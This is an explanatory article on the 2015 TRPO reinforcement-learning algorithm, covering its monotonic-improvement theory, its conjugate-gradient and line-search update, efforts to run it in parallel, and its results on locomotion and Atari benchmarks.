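# Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO): the 2015 algorithm, its results and its descendants

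## What is TRPO, and why does it limit how much a policy may change?

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. It improves the program's decision rule in a series of updates and limits how much each one can change the rule's behaviour. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) started from a proof that a certain kind of cautious update never makes the rule worse. They then loosened the method to make it fast enough to train neural networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games.

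John Schulman, Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Michael Jordan and Philipp Moritz, all of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the paper and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Lille in July 2015. It received an honourable mention in ICML's Test of Time Award in 2025.

### A robot with one parameter

A toy problem illustrates most of the theory. A hopping robot starts each episode in the state "steady" and has two actions, a gentle push and a hard push. A gentle push earns 1 point and ends the episode. A hard push earns 3 points but leaves the robot "leaning", and it must then push once more. From "leaning", a gentle push rights the robot for no points, and a hard push topples it and loses 10 points.

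The robot's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. TRPO's policies are neural networks, often with thousands of parameters, but this robot's policy has only one, the probability p of pushing hard, which is the same in both states. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. These episodes are so short that γ can stay at 1. The average return over many episodes is 1 + 2p − 10p², which peaks at 1.1 when p is 0.1.

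Suppose the robot currently pushes hard 5% of the time, for an average return of 1.075. The value function gives the expected return from each state under the current policy, which is 1.075 for steady and −0.5 for leaning. An action's advantage is its expected return minus the value of the state in which it is taken. Pushing hard while steady earns 3 points and leaves the robot leaning, so its advantage is 3 − 0.5 − 1.075 = 1.425. The gentle push has an advantage of −0.075. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the advantages sum to zero, as they do in every state.

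A policy gradient method uses sampled episodes to estimate which direction of change in the parameters raises the expected return fastest, then moves them in that direction. Here the slope is +1, so the robot should push hard more often, and moving to p = 0.1 achieves the largest possible gain. But the slope doesn't show how far to move. Moving to p = 0.9999 follows the same gradient and lowers the return to about −7.

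A bad step also spoils the next batch of data, because a reinforcement learner collects that batch with its updated policy. In supervised learning, the training set stays the same, so the next step can repair the harm. But over a thousand episodes at p = 0.9999, the robot falls nearly every time and most likely never pushes gently, so the batch contains no evidence that gentle pushes are better. This is why Mutschler warns students in the lecture slides *Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that too large a step can be disastrous even when the gradient is right.

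Keeping the parameters close together is not a reliable remedy. OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a page written for students, explains that seemingly small differences in parameters can make very large differences in performance. Even a single parameter can show the problem. If a network uses the S-shaped logistic curve to turn an unbounded number into a probability, adding 1 to that number raises a probability of 5% to 12.5%, but raises one of 50% to 73%. TRPO therefore measures a step by the change in behaviour, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. At the limit of 0.01 that Schulman and colleagues used in their experiments, one update could move the toy robot from p = 0.05 to about 0.087.

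Limiting how much a policy may change does not fix every shortage of data. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) studied gradient ascent with infinitely small steps on a problem with two states, i and j. As the policy improved at i, the learner spent more time there, and the share of time it spent at j fell from 20% to as little as one in ten million. The reward plateaued for a very long time, because further progress depended on experience at j. Kakade and Langford addressed this by letting the learner restart from a wide spread of states. Basic TRPO does not use such restarts, which makes it easier to apply but leaves it vulnerable to this problem.

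### Judging a new policy by the old policy's experience

To choose a sensible step size, a learner needs to estimate how well a new policy would perform before running it. TRPO starts from an identity by Kakade and Langford that is exact for any two policies. If η is the expected return, π the old policy, π′ the new one and A the old policy's advantages, then η(π′) equals η(π) plus the expected discounted sum of A over the states and actions visited under π′.

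The proof starts from the definition of an action's advantage, which is, on average, the action's reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Adding these up along an episode cancels the value of every state after the first, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the rewards minus the value of the starting state, which is the new return minus the old.

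Grouping the sum by state gives the form that matters for TRPO:

η(π′) = η(π) + Σₛ ρ′(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A(s, a)

Here ρ′(s) counts how often the new policy π′ visits state s, with later visits discounted. If π′ has a non-negative average advantage in every state, the return cannot fall, whatever the visit counts are. But when the advantages are estimated and a neural network cannot adjust the policy in each state separately, the average advantage will almost always be negative in some states. Whether the return rises or falls then depends on the counts, which depend on π′ in a complicated way, and there is no data on them until π′ has run.

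Schulman and colleagues therefore optimise a surrogate objective, L, which uses the old policy's visit counts ρ in place of ρ′:

L(π′) = η(π) + Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A(s, a)

The toy robot shows how much error the swap can introduce. Moving p from 0.05 to 0.1 gains 0.075 in the steady state and loses 0.5 on each visit to the leaning state. The new policy leans in 10% of episodes, so the true gain is 0.075 − 0.05 = 0.025. The surrogate uses the old policy's 5% and gives 0.075 − 0.025 = 0.05, twice the true gain. If p instead rises to 0.9999, the surrogate is 2.02 but the true return is −7.

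In this example the surrogate exceeds the true return by exactly 10 times the square of the change in p, so the two have the same value and slope at the old policy. This first-order agreement holds for any policy that varies smoothly with its parameters. It means that a sufficiently small step that raises the surrogate also raises the return. First-order agreement doesn't determine how small the step must be, so the theory had to add a bound on the squared term.

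### From mixtures to all policies

Kakade and Langford had such a bound for one special kind of update, which they called conservative policy iteration. The learner finds a policy that is greedy, or nearly so, with respect to the current advantages. It then adopts a mixture: with probability α it acts on the greedy policy, otherwise on the old one. In the notation above, and slightly simplified, their result is

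η(new) ≥ L(new) − 2εγα²/(1−γ)²

where ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the greedy policy has in any state. The penalty grows with the square of α while the surrogate's gain grows in proportion to α, so some small positive α always helps if the surrogate gain is positive. The safe values are tiny, though. Take rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and a greedy policy whose advantage, on returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averages 0.1 over the states visited. Kakade and Langford's recipe then sets α to 0.00025 and guarantees a rise of 0.00125 on that scale.

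Mixtures are also awkward to use with neural networks. A blend of two networks is not generally a network of the same design, so each update would add another network for the learner to carry. Schulman and colleagues removed the restriction. Their Theorem 1 covers any pair of stochastic policies and replaces the mixing weight with the total variation between them, which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, or the amount of probability moved. Let α now be the largest total variation in any state, and ε the largest advantage in absolute value of any action in any state. Then

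η(new) ≥ L(new) − 4εγα²/(1−γ)²

One version of the paper prints a 2 in place of the 4 in its main text, but both proofs in the appendix arrive at 4. (That version also counts costs, which the learner minimises, so its inequalities point the other way.)

The main proof uses a technique called coupling, which runs the old and new policies side by side from the same starting state with the same random numbers. If the policies differ by at most α in total variation in every state, the draws can be arranged so that both pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α in each state. As long as they have picked the same actions, they are in the same state, and the surrogate makes no error about where the new policy is. An error is possible only after they first disagree, and the probability that they disagree before step t is at most 1 − (1−α)ᵗ.

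Even then, the error is limited. The old policy's advantages average to zero in each state, so the new policy's average advantage there comes only from draws where the two policies choose different actions, and its size is at most 2αε. Two such averages, one for each policy's state, differ by at most 4αε. Multiplying this by the chance of an earlier disagreement and summing over discounted time gives the theorem. The bound contains α squared because real harm takes two disagreements, one that brings the new policy to an unfamiliar state and another that makes it act differently there. The toy robot loses this way when it makes an unplanned hard push while steady and then another while leaning.

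Since the square of total variation never exceeds the KL divergence, the bound also holds in KL form:

return ≥ surrogate − C × maximum KL, with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)²

The maximum is over all states. This bound leads directly to an algorithm that, at each update, chooses the policy that maximises the right-hand side. At the old policy, the KL is zero and the surrogate equals the return, so the right-hand side equals the current return. The maximising policy makes the right-hand side at least that large, and its true return is at least as large as the right-hand side. So no update can lower the return. The argument assumes exact advantages, and Schulman and colleagues left estimation error out of the theory.

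### How small the guaranteed steps are

Schulman and colleagues remarked that the penalty coefficient C from their theory would make steps very small in practice. With γ = 0.99, the value in their locomotion and Atari experiments, their formula gives C = 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001 = 39,600 if ε = 1. A maximum KL of 0.01 then gives a penalty of 396.

The possible gain is nowhere near that. A KL of 0.01 allows a total variation of at most 0.1, so the new policy's average advantage in any state is at most 0.2. Discounted time adds up to 1/(1−γ) = 100 steps, which puts a ceiling of 20 on the surrogate's gain. The gain shrinks with the square root of the KL and the penalty shrinks with the KL itself, so they meet eventually:

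| Maximum KL | Largest possible surrogate gain | Penalty | Best change the bound can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 396 | −376 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 3.96 | −1.96 |
| 0.000026 | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0 |
| 0.0000064 | 0.51 | 0.25 | +0.25 |

The theorem can guarantee improvement only when the KL divergence is below roughly 0.000026, and the most improvement it can guarantee in one update is about 0.25. This threshold does not depend on ε, because the gain and the penalty both scale with ε. A KL limit of 0.01 is about 390 times the threshold.

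Much of the 396 comes from the last line of the proof, which rounds a sum up to get a simpler formula. Without the rounding, the penalty at a KL of 0.01 is about 36, still well above 20, and the threshold rises to about 0.0001. At a KL of 0.01, the theorem is also weaker than the facts used to prove it, because combining the same limit on average advantages with the exact identity shows that no policy within that maximum KL can lose more than 20.

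The main cause is the factor (1−γ)², which turns an effective horizon of 100 steps into a multiplier of 10,000. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a sample-based version of the theory confines updates to a total variation of (1−γ)/(8γ). This limit is about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and zero at γ = 1, where the policy cannot change at all. The same problem arises in training language models, where each token counts as an action. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the classical error bounds grow with the square of the sequence length and guarantee nothing on long tasks. They derived bounds that grow more slowly, including one that grows only in proportion to length.

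### A bound for the average KL

The size of C and the maximum KL divergence over states both make Theorem 1 hard to use as it stands. A learner that does not know all the states cannot compute the maximum, and in a large problem one obscure state could rule out a good update. In practice, TRPO limits the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits, a substitution that was a heuristic in 2015.

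Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, gave it a theoretical footing. The central lemma says that the shift in the distribution of visited states is at most a constant times the average total variation between the policies, where the average runs over the old policy's own visits. A large change of behaviour in a state that the old policy hardly ever reaches therefore contributes little. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, carried this over to KL divergence and derived a worst case for a trust region update, meaning one that maximises the surrogate subject to a limit δ on the average KL. The return can fall by at most

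√(2δ) × γε/(1−γ)²

where ε is now the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. The argument is short: the old policy is itself a permitted choice with a surrogate gain of zero, so the chosen policy has a surrogate gain of at least zero, and only the error term can do harm.

This bound limits how much an update can reduce performance, but it doesn't guarantee improvement. It is also very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it allows a fall of about 1,400 in a single update. The identity alone rules out any fall greater than 100, because no state can contribute less than −1 and discounted time adds up to 100 steps. At this γ, the bound improves on that limit only if δ is below about 0.00005. Achiam and colleagues did establish that the average KL is a legitimate quantity to control, since the largest possible fall goes to zero as δ does. They could also have built an algorithm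 with a penalty that guaranteed improvement at every step. But they judged that with γ close to 1 the penalty would be so large that the steps might be small, so they chose a fixed limit on the average KL, as TRPO does.

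## How does TRPO compute an update, and how was it made to run in parallel?

The algorithm that Schulman and colleagues ran differs from their theory in three ways. It replaces the oversized KL penalty with a hard limit δ, because they found it hard to choose a smaller penalty that worked reliably. It limits the average KL, because limiting the maximum would impose a separate constraint for every state. It also ignores the error in estimating advantages from samples. Kakade and Langford accounted for this error in their analysis, and Schulman and colleagues noted that the same arguments would apply to theirs.

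Each update therefore has to maximise the surrogate while keeping the average KL within δ, approximately and from data.

### Collecting data and scoring actions

Each iteration starts by running the current policy in the environment to collect a batch of experience. In single path, the simpler of two sampling schemes, the learner runs ordinary episodes and estimates each action's value as the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it. The surrogate can use this value in place of the action's advantage, which is the action's value minus the value of the state. Because the state's value is the same for every action, the substitution shifts the surrogate by a constant and leaves the best policy unchanged. Subtracting the state's value does reduce noise, and OpenAI's teaching version of TRPO fits a separate value function to do this.

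All the actions in the batch came from the old policy, so TRPO has to reweight them to judge a new one. It multiplies each estimated value by the probability ratio, which is the new policy's probability of the sampled action divided by the old policy's. Apart from constants, the surrogate is then

L(π′) ≈ average over the batch of [π′(a|s) / π(a|s)] × estimated value of a in s

If the toy robot's p rises from 0.05 to 0.087, hard pushes get a ratio of 1.74 and gentle pushes a ratio of 0.96. These ratios weight the batch as if it contained 74% more hard pushes than it did.

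Single path yields little information about rare situations. At p = 0.05, the robot leans in about 50 of every 1,000 episodes and topples in two or three of them. The other scheme, vine, collects more data from such states by returning to them. After running some ordinary episodes, the learner picks a set of the states visited, resets the simulator to each one and tries several actions from it, following each action with a short run. It could put the toy robot back in the leaning state and try both pushes any number of times.

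Schulman and colleagues used about four of these branches per state. They used the same sequence of random numbers for every branch from a state, so that differences in the results came more from the first action and less from chance. They drew the branch actions from the current policy on the locomotion tasks and with equal probability on Atari, where this sometimes improved exploration.

For the same number of action values, vine's estimates are much less noisy, but each value requires an extra run. In the Atari experiments, an iteration took 400,000 simulator steps with vine and 100,000 with single path. Unlike single path, vine also needs a simulator that can return to an arbitrary state, so it can't be used on a physical robot.

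### Finding a direction

TRPO approximates both the surrogate objective and the KL constraint near the current parameters. It treats the surrogate as linear, with gradient g equal to the policy gradient. The KL needs a quadratic approximation because its minimum is zero, at the current policy, so its slope there is also zero. For a small parameter change x, the average KL is about ½xᵀAx, where A is the Fisher information matrix, the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. A measures how strongly each parameter change alters the policy's behaviour.

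With these approximations the best step has a formula. Its direction s solves the equation As = g, which makes s the natural gradient, the policy gradient multiplied by the inverse of A. A step of βs has a KL of about ½β²sᵀAs, and setting this equal to δ gives

β = √(2δ / sᵀAs)

For example, a policy might have two parameters, with A diagonal with entries 100 and 1, g = (1, 1) and δ = 0.01. Both parameters raise the surrogate equally fast, but the KL is 100 times as sensitive to the first. Then s = (0.01, 1), sᵀAs = 1.01 and β is about 0.141, so the step is about (0.0014, 0.141), almost entirely in the second parameter, which changes the policy's behaviour less.

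A plain gradient step of the same length would move both parameters by about 0.1 and produce a KL of about 0.5, fifty times the limit. If the plain step is shrunk to meet the limit, it moves each parameter by 0.014 and raises the linear estimate of the surrogate by 0.028. TRPO's step raises that estimate by 0.142 for the same KL.

### Avoiding the full matrix

For a neural network, A is too big to store comfortably, let alone invert. Shao and Luk (2017), in *Customised Pearlmutter Propagation*, used a policy with 57,634 parameters to control a simulated humanoid robot, which gives A 3.3 billion entries.

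TRPO avoids this by using the conjugate gradient method, which solves As = g using only products of A with a vector. It starts from s = 0. At each stage it multiplies A by the current search direction, uses the result to decide how far to move s, and picks a new direction that does not undo earlier progress. In the two-parameter example, the first stage gives (0.0198, 0.0198) and the second gives (0.01, 1), the exact answer. A large network might need thousands of stages for an exact answer, but Schulman and colleagues stopped at ten and found that more stages did not make the policy improve faster.

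Each of these Fisher-vector products takes two differentiations. The program first computes the gradient of the average KL with respect to the parameters and takes its dot product with the vector x. It then differentiates the resulting number to get Ax without forming the full matrix. This works even though the KL gradient is zero at the current policy, because the second differentiation measures the gradient's rate of change, which is not zero.

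Schulman and colleagues described a method that needs slightly less computation. It calculates how x would change the network's outputs in each state, weights those changes by their effect on the action distribution, and passes the result back through the network. For a robot whose actions are drawn from a normal distribution, the weight on a change in the mean is one divided by the variance, so the same shift counts for more when the policy is less random.

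A Fisher-vector product takes about as much computation as a gradient, so computing ten per update on the full batch would take more than 90% of the optimiser's computing time. Schulman and colleagues used only 10% of the batch for these products, which reduced the computation for all ten to about that of one gradient. The rougher estimate was acceptable because the Fisher matrix A only sets the scale for measuring steps. The gradient itself still uses all the data.

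OpenAI's version and Shao and Luk's both include a further adjustment called damping, which adds 0.1 to each diagonal entry of A. For a parameter with a gradient of 1 and a diagonal entry of 0.0001, damping reduces s from 10,000 to about 10.

How much this slows training depends on what else the computer has to do. Shao and Luk, who averaged their products over a whole batch of 50,000 samples, found that conjugate gradient took around 80% of the computation after the data were collected. *Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation* (2017) compares TRPO with A2C, an ordinary policy gradient method. On robots simulated in MuJoCo, TRPO processed 593 to 637 timesteps a second and A2C 624 to 651, so TRPO was only slightly slower. On Atari games, TRPO processed 160 to 177 and A2C 1,010 to 1,162. The Atari games ran in parallel while the robot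 episodes ran one after another, so the update was probably a larger share of the work on Atari. *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (2026) reports that TRPO with ten conjugate-gradient steps took 0.95 to 1.03 times as long to run as PPO, its simpler successor, on six simulated-robot tasks.

### Setting the length

The formula for β relies on approximations that become less accurate as the step gets longer, so TRPO checks the step before taking it. It computes the true surrogate and the true average KL on the batch. If the surrogate has not improved or the KL exceeds δ, it shortens the step by a constant factor and checks again.

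Even the toy robot needs this check. Suppose a logistic curve converts its one parameter into p. The formula gives a step from p = 0.05 to about 0.092, where the KL is 0.0122, over the limit of 0.01. Shortening the step by a fifth gives p = 0.081 and a KL of 0.0075, which is within the limit. The limit would have allowed p to reach 0.087, so the shortened step is slightly smaller than it needed to be.

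According to OpenAI's page for students, which uses this factor of 0.8 by default, the search usually accepts the first step and, when it doesn't, usually shortens it only once. But Schulman and colleagues reported that without the search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined performance. The search is worth keeping even if it rarely changes the step, because one bad step can spoil the next batch of data.

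The natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2002, uses the same direction s. In its usual form, the user chooses a fixed multiplier for s, whereas TRPO calculates a new multiplier, β, at every update. Suppose a fixed multiplier of 0.141 suits the two-parameter example. If the rewards grow tenfold, so do the gradient and the step, and the KL grows a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1. If the gradient instead shrinks tenfold, the KL falls to 0.0001 and learning becomes very slow. TRPO's step is the same in all three cases, because β shrinks as s grows. Schulman and colleagues found that calculating β at every update significantly improved performance on larger problems.

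Sources differ on what "natural policy gradient" means. OpenAI's page uses the term for a version that already calculates the step length β from δ, so TRPO adds only the line search. In Kakade's usage, TRPO adds both the adaptive step length and the line search.

### The request for a 15-fold speedup

In 2015, each Atari run of 500 updates took Schulman and colleagues about 30 hours on a 16-core computer. Two entries in OpenAI's *Requests for Research*, a public list of problems for newcomers and enthusiasts, concerned TRPO. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the official GitHub repository to 7 June 2016. OpenAI has since archived it.

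In one entry, *Parallel TRPO*, OpenAI asked for an implementation that would use multiple computers to run 15 times faster in wall-clock time than Schulman's single-threaded code on the MuJoCo or Atari tasks in its Gym collection. It rated the difficulty 2 out of 3. Entrants could simulate the parallel computers on a single core. OpenAI expected some speedup to be possible but thought it less obvious that "only 20x more nodes" would be enough for a 15-fold one.

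The doubt was reasonable, because work that can't be split among machines takes just as long however many there are. Even with no time lost to communication, 20 machines give a 15-fold speedup only if such work makes up less than about 1.8% of the original running time.

Kevin Frans worked on running TRPO in parallel, with advice from Schulman and Danijar Hafner. He timed a run on Reacher, a simple simulated-arm task, and found that most of the time was spent collecting the 20,000 timesteps of experience needed before each update. This work is easy to split because TRPO keeps the policy fixed until the batch is complete. Several processes can each run their own copy of the policy and environment without communicating, and their combined batch is as good as one collected by a single process. If an algorithm updated after every timestep, its parallel copies would diverge unless they kept exchanging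 parameters.

A single process can run episodes until it has enough timesteps, but separate processes need their workload set in advance. According to *WALL-E* (2019), a report on a similar parallel system, Frans and Hafner estimated the number of episodes by dividing the desired number of timesteps by the average episode length under the previous policy.

On a five-core machine, two threads halved Frans's collection time and three cut it by two thirds. The gains flattened from four threads on. Frans thought the hardware was probably the limit and expected more cores to help. OpenAI's list gives the overall result as a 3-fold speedup on 4 cores.

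A threefold speedup on four cores and a 15-fold speedup on 20 machines are both 75% efficient, but the first is much easier to reach. It is possible even if as much as 11% of the work isn't split among the cores. If 11% of the work weren't split among 20 machines, the speedup would be only about 6.4-fold.

A second experiment gave a similar figure. *Parallelizing TRPO*, a tutorial for the distributed-computing framework Ray, uses a modified copy of Schulman's code from the account of Philipp Moritz, one of TRPO's authors, and parallelizes only the data collection. On the game Pong, with eight episodes running at a time on one rented server, the first ten iterations took 42 seconds instead of 106, a speedup of about 2.5. If data collection ran exactly eight times faster, about 31% of the original time was spent on other work, and more cores could not have raised the speedup much past three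 unless the update was parallelized too.

### Using less experience

Frans also tried to reduce the amount of experience needed by changing the batch size and the KL limit during training. Smaller batches allow more frequent updates but make each one less accurate. On Reacher, 1,000 timesteps per update still worked, with occasional collapses in performance. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the policy barely improved with the same setting. A batch of 5,000 timesteps worked best on both, but Frans did not expect one value to suit every task.

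Frans raised the KL limit and shrank the batch while rewards were rising, and did the opposite when they weren't. Adapting either setting alone beat the original fixed values. Adapting both worked on Reacher but failed badly on Swimmer and HalfCheetah. Large updates based on little data had put the policy in a state that no single update could repair, and random fluctuations in reward then pushed the settings back and forth. Frans fixed this by requiring a 5% improvement before the batch could shrink and comparing the last ten updates with the ten before them. With those changes, adapting both settings consistently performed near the top.

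This work was closer to the second TRPO entry on the list. That entry asked for a version that would need a third as much experience on all of Gym's MuJoCo tasks without a loss in final reward, ideally with the same settings for every task. OpenAI gave the problem its top difficulty rating, 3 out of 3, and warned that it would probably take new ideas. The list contains no solution. Parallel computing would not have helped, because extra machines collect data faster but do not reduce the amount the algorithm needs. On a physical robot, that amount may matter more than the computing time.

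### Splitting the update as well

To get close to 15-fold, an implementation must also divide the policy update among the machines. The gradient is an average over the batch, so each machine can compute it on its own share of the data and the machines can then average the results. They can compute Fisher-vector products the same way, because A is itself an average over states. Each conjugate-gradient step then requires the machines to exchange one vector with as many entries as the policy has parameters (33,500 for the original Atari network), so they must all wait for one another about ten times per update.

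In July 2017, OpenAI released parallel versions of TRPO and PPO that use MPI, a standard system for passing data between processes. The instructions for *trpo_mpi* include an example that trains on Pong for 10 million timesteps with 16 processes, but they don't report a measured speedup. OmniSafe, a library for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, also averages gradients across processes, and it computes Fisher-vector products on a subsample, as the original TRPO did. In *Requests for Research 2.0*, OpenAI asked whether workers could communicate less by updating independently and averaging their parameters only occasionally.

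Shao and Luk sped up the update on a single machine instead, by building the Fisher-vector product into a reconfigurable chip. Compared with six-threaded software on an ordinary processor, the chip ran the conjugate-gradient calculation 20.7 times faster for a four-legged robot (0.19 seconds, down from 3.98) and 13.5 times faster for the humanoid (0.89 seconds, down from 12.0). If that calculation accounts for 80% of the update, as in their profile, a 20.7-fold speedup would make the whole update about 4.2 times faster, not counting simulation time.

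No published implementation is known to have met the 15-fold target on OpenAI's terms, and Frans's is the only solution on the list. Researchers can now speed up the slow part that Frans identified in a different way, by running thousands of simulated environments at once on a graphics processor. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) trained three algorithms that keep a learner within a safety limit, including a variant of TRPO, in about 8,000 parallel environments. They reached rewards comparable to those in the standard setting and kept to the limit better, in substantially less time.

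## What did TRPO achieve on locomotion and Atari, and what explains it?

Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on simulated robot locomotion and Atari games. In the locomotion experiments, the policy received the robot's positions and velocities and set the torque at each joint. In the Atari experiments, it received images of the screen and chose which buttons to press. The locomotion experiments are more useful for explaining why TRPO works because they included versions of the algorithm with one part changed.

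### Swimming, hopping and walking

Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on three two-dimensional robots in the MuJoCo simulator: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. All three earned reward for forward speed, with a small penalty for effort. The hopper and walker could also score about 1 by standing still, so a positive score did not show that they had learned to move.

The policies were small networks, with 364 parameters for the swimmer, 4,806 for the hopper and 8,206 for the walker. Each run made 200 updates, with 50,000 simulated steps per update for the swimmer (10 million in total) and 1 million for the hopper and walker (200 million in total). Schulman and colleagues added an easy fourth problem, cart-pole, in which a policy with six parameters balances a pole on a moving cart. They averaged the results over five runs of each method.

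Both of TRPO's sampling schemes, single path and vine, solved all four problems and found the best solutions. The most important comparison was with the natural policy gradient, which uses a fixed multiplier. Schulman and colleagues tried multipliers a factor of three apart and kept the one with the best final performance. The natural gradient did well on cart-pole and the swimmer but never produced a gait that moved the hopper or walker forward. It scored actions the same way as single path, so the difference must come from how TRPO chooses and checks the length of its steps.

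Another comparison tested limiting the average KL divergence against limiting the maximum. Limiting the maximum was practical only on cart-pole, where it led to slightly slower learning but a similar result. This is reassuring, although the cart-pole policy had only six parameters, far fewer than a typical neural network. A further version estimated the Fisher matrix from sampled gradients instead of calculating it from the policy's action distribution, and it learned at a similar rate.

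The last two methods compared with TRPO, the cross-entropy method (CEM) and covariance matrix adaptation (CMA), use no gradients. They test many random variations of the parameters and shift towards those that score best. Both performed poorly on the larger problems, which Schulman and colleagues attributed to such methods needing more samples as the number of parameters grows.

Most earlier work on learned locomotion used hand-designed policies with notions of balance and stepping built in. Schulman and colleagues knew of no previous work that had learned all of these tasks from scratch with a generic method and general-purpose policies.

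### Seven Atari games

For each of seven Atari games, TRPO made 500 updates to a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with 33,500 parameters. The network design and settings were the same for every game. The paper compared TRPO with deep Q-learning, a 2013 method that learns the value of each action, and with UCC-I, a 2014 method that combines tree search with supervised learning.

| Game | Human expert | Deep Q-learning | UCC-I | TRPO, single path | TRPO, vine |
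|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,456 | 4,092 | 5,702 | 1,425 | 860 |
| Breakout | 31.0 | 168 | 380 | 10.8 | 34.2 |
| Enduro | 368 | 470 | 741 | 535 | 431 |
| Pong | −3.0 | 20.0 | 21 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Q*bert | 18,900 | 1,952 | 20,025 | 1,974 | 7,733 |
| Seaquest | 28,010 | 1,705 | 2,995 | 1,909 | 788 |
| Space Invaders | 3,690 | 581 | 692 | 568 | 450 |

Single path beat deep Q-learning on four games and vine beat it on two. Neither beat UCC-I on any game. The wins are uncertain because each TRPO score comes from a single run. Schulman and colleagues warned that performance varied substantially between runs, but said they had no time to measure the variation. Single path's lead on Q*bert is only about 1%, which one lucky run could easily produce. The two versions of TRPO also differ by a factor of three on Breakout and four on Q*bert, although vine used 200 million simulated steps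 per game and single path only 50 million.

Schulman and colleagues presented the results as evidence of generality. Their rivals had designed methods specifically for Atari, whereas TRPO trained policies both for walking and for playing games from images, with the same KL limit and discount factor. That claim has held up better than a claim to the best scores would have, because later programs play these games far better than any method the paper compared.

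### Better estimates of the advantage

Single path's score for an action includes the luck of every later action. The same five researchers soon addressed this. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, reduced the noise with a learned value function V. At each step t, they calculated how much better events had turned out than V predicted:

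eₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward and sₜ the state. Their estimate of the advantage is a weighted sum of these errors:

eₜ + γλeₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²eₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later errors count. Suppose the toy robot pushes hard while steady. With λ = 0 and a correct V, the estimate is always 3 − 0.5 − 1.075 = 1.425, which is exactly right. With λ = 1, the estimate is right on average but much noisier, because it is 1.925 if the robot then rights itself and −8.075 if it topples.

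Setting λ = 1 helps when V is wrong. If V gives the leaning state a value of 0 instead of −0.5, the λ = 0 estimate becomes 1.925 every time, and more data will not correct it. The λ = 1 estimates stay the same because the leaning state's value cancels out.

Intermediate values of λ worked best in most of the experiments. The researchers used TRPO to update the policy and a similar trust region method to fit the value function V. A simulated three-dimensional two-legged robot learned a fast, stable gait in 1,000 updates of 50,000 steps each, with the best results at λ between 0.96 and 0.99. Training took about two hours of computing and covered 5.8 days of simulated time. It used 50 million steps in total, a quarter of the number used for the simpler two-dimensional walker. The same method trained a four-legged robot to walk and the two-legged one to stand up from lying on its back.

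These experiments also included a condition that used no learned value function and subtracted only the average return at each timestep. The value function always helped on the standing task, and the best results on the four-legged robot came from using one with λ = 0.96. TRPO updated the policy in every condition, so these gains came from better advantage estimates, not from the trust region.

### A wider benchmark

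Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, compared TRPO with other methods on 31 tasks, using five random seeds for each. Schulman and Abbeel were among the authors. The scores are average returns over the whole of training, so they reward fast learning as well as a good final policy. These are the results on the seven locomotion tasks:

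| Task | REINFORCE | TNPG | TRPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 92 | 96 | 96 | 86 |
| Hopper | 714 | 1,155 | 1,183 | 267 |
| 2D Walker | 507 | 1,383 | 1,194 | 318 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,183 | 1,730 | 1,914 | 2,149 |
| Ant | 548 | 706 | 730 | 326 |
| Simple Humanoid | 128 | 255 | 270 | 99 |
| Full Humanoid | 262 | 288 | 287 | 119 |

REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient. TNPG, the truncated natural policy gradient, is essentially TRPO without the line search. DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) reuses stored experience, which made it faster on Half-Cheetah but less stable in general.

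TRPO and TNPG led on six of the seven tasks with similar results, though TNPG was clearly ahead on the 2D Walker. Since TNPG does about as well without the line search, most of TRPO's advantage over the natural gradient in 2015 probably came from calculating the step length.

Duan and colleagues wrote that the line search let TRPO take larger steps safely. They reported that the best KL limit on Swimmer was 0.1 for TRPO and 0.05 for TNPG, but their appendix lists these two values the other way round, so this evidence is weak.

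TRPO scored more than twice as much as REINFORCE on the 2D Walker. Both subtracted the same kind of simple linear value function from the returns, so a better value function can't easily explain the gap. Duan and colleagues found that REINFORCE's steps sometimes changed the policy drastically even at a small learning rate. Its walkers tended to leap forward and fall over, which earned reward quickly but prevented a steady gait.

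TRPO may have led partly because its settings carried over well between tasks. Duan and colleagues tuned each method's settings on Swimmer and Ant, then used the better of the two sets on the other locomotion tasks. TRPO beat REINFORCE by 4% on Swimmer and 33% on Ant, but by over 60% on four of the five tasks that weren't used for tuning.

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* when they compared the two ways of setting the natural gradient's step length. A single KL-based setting worked on their versions of the swimmer, hopper and walker, whereas a fixed multiplier that suited one robot did not suit the others and often made learning diverge.

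The benchmark also included four tasks that required a robot to combine movement with higher-level decisions, such as finding its way through a maze. Neither TRPO nor any other method tested made meaningful progress on them.

### The case for value estimation

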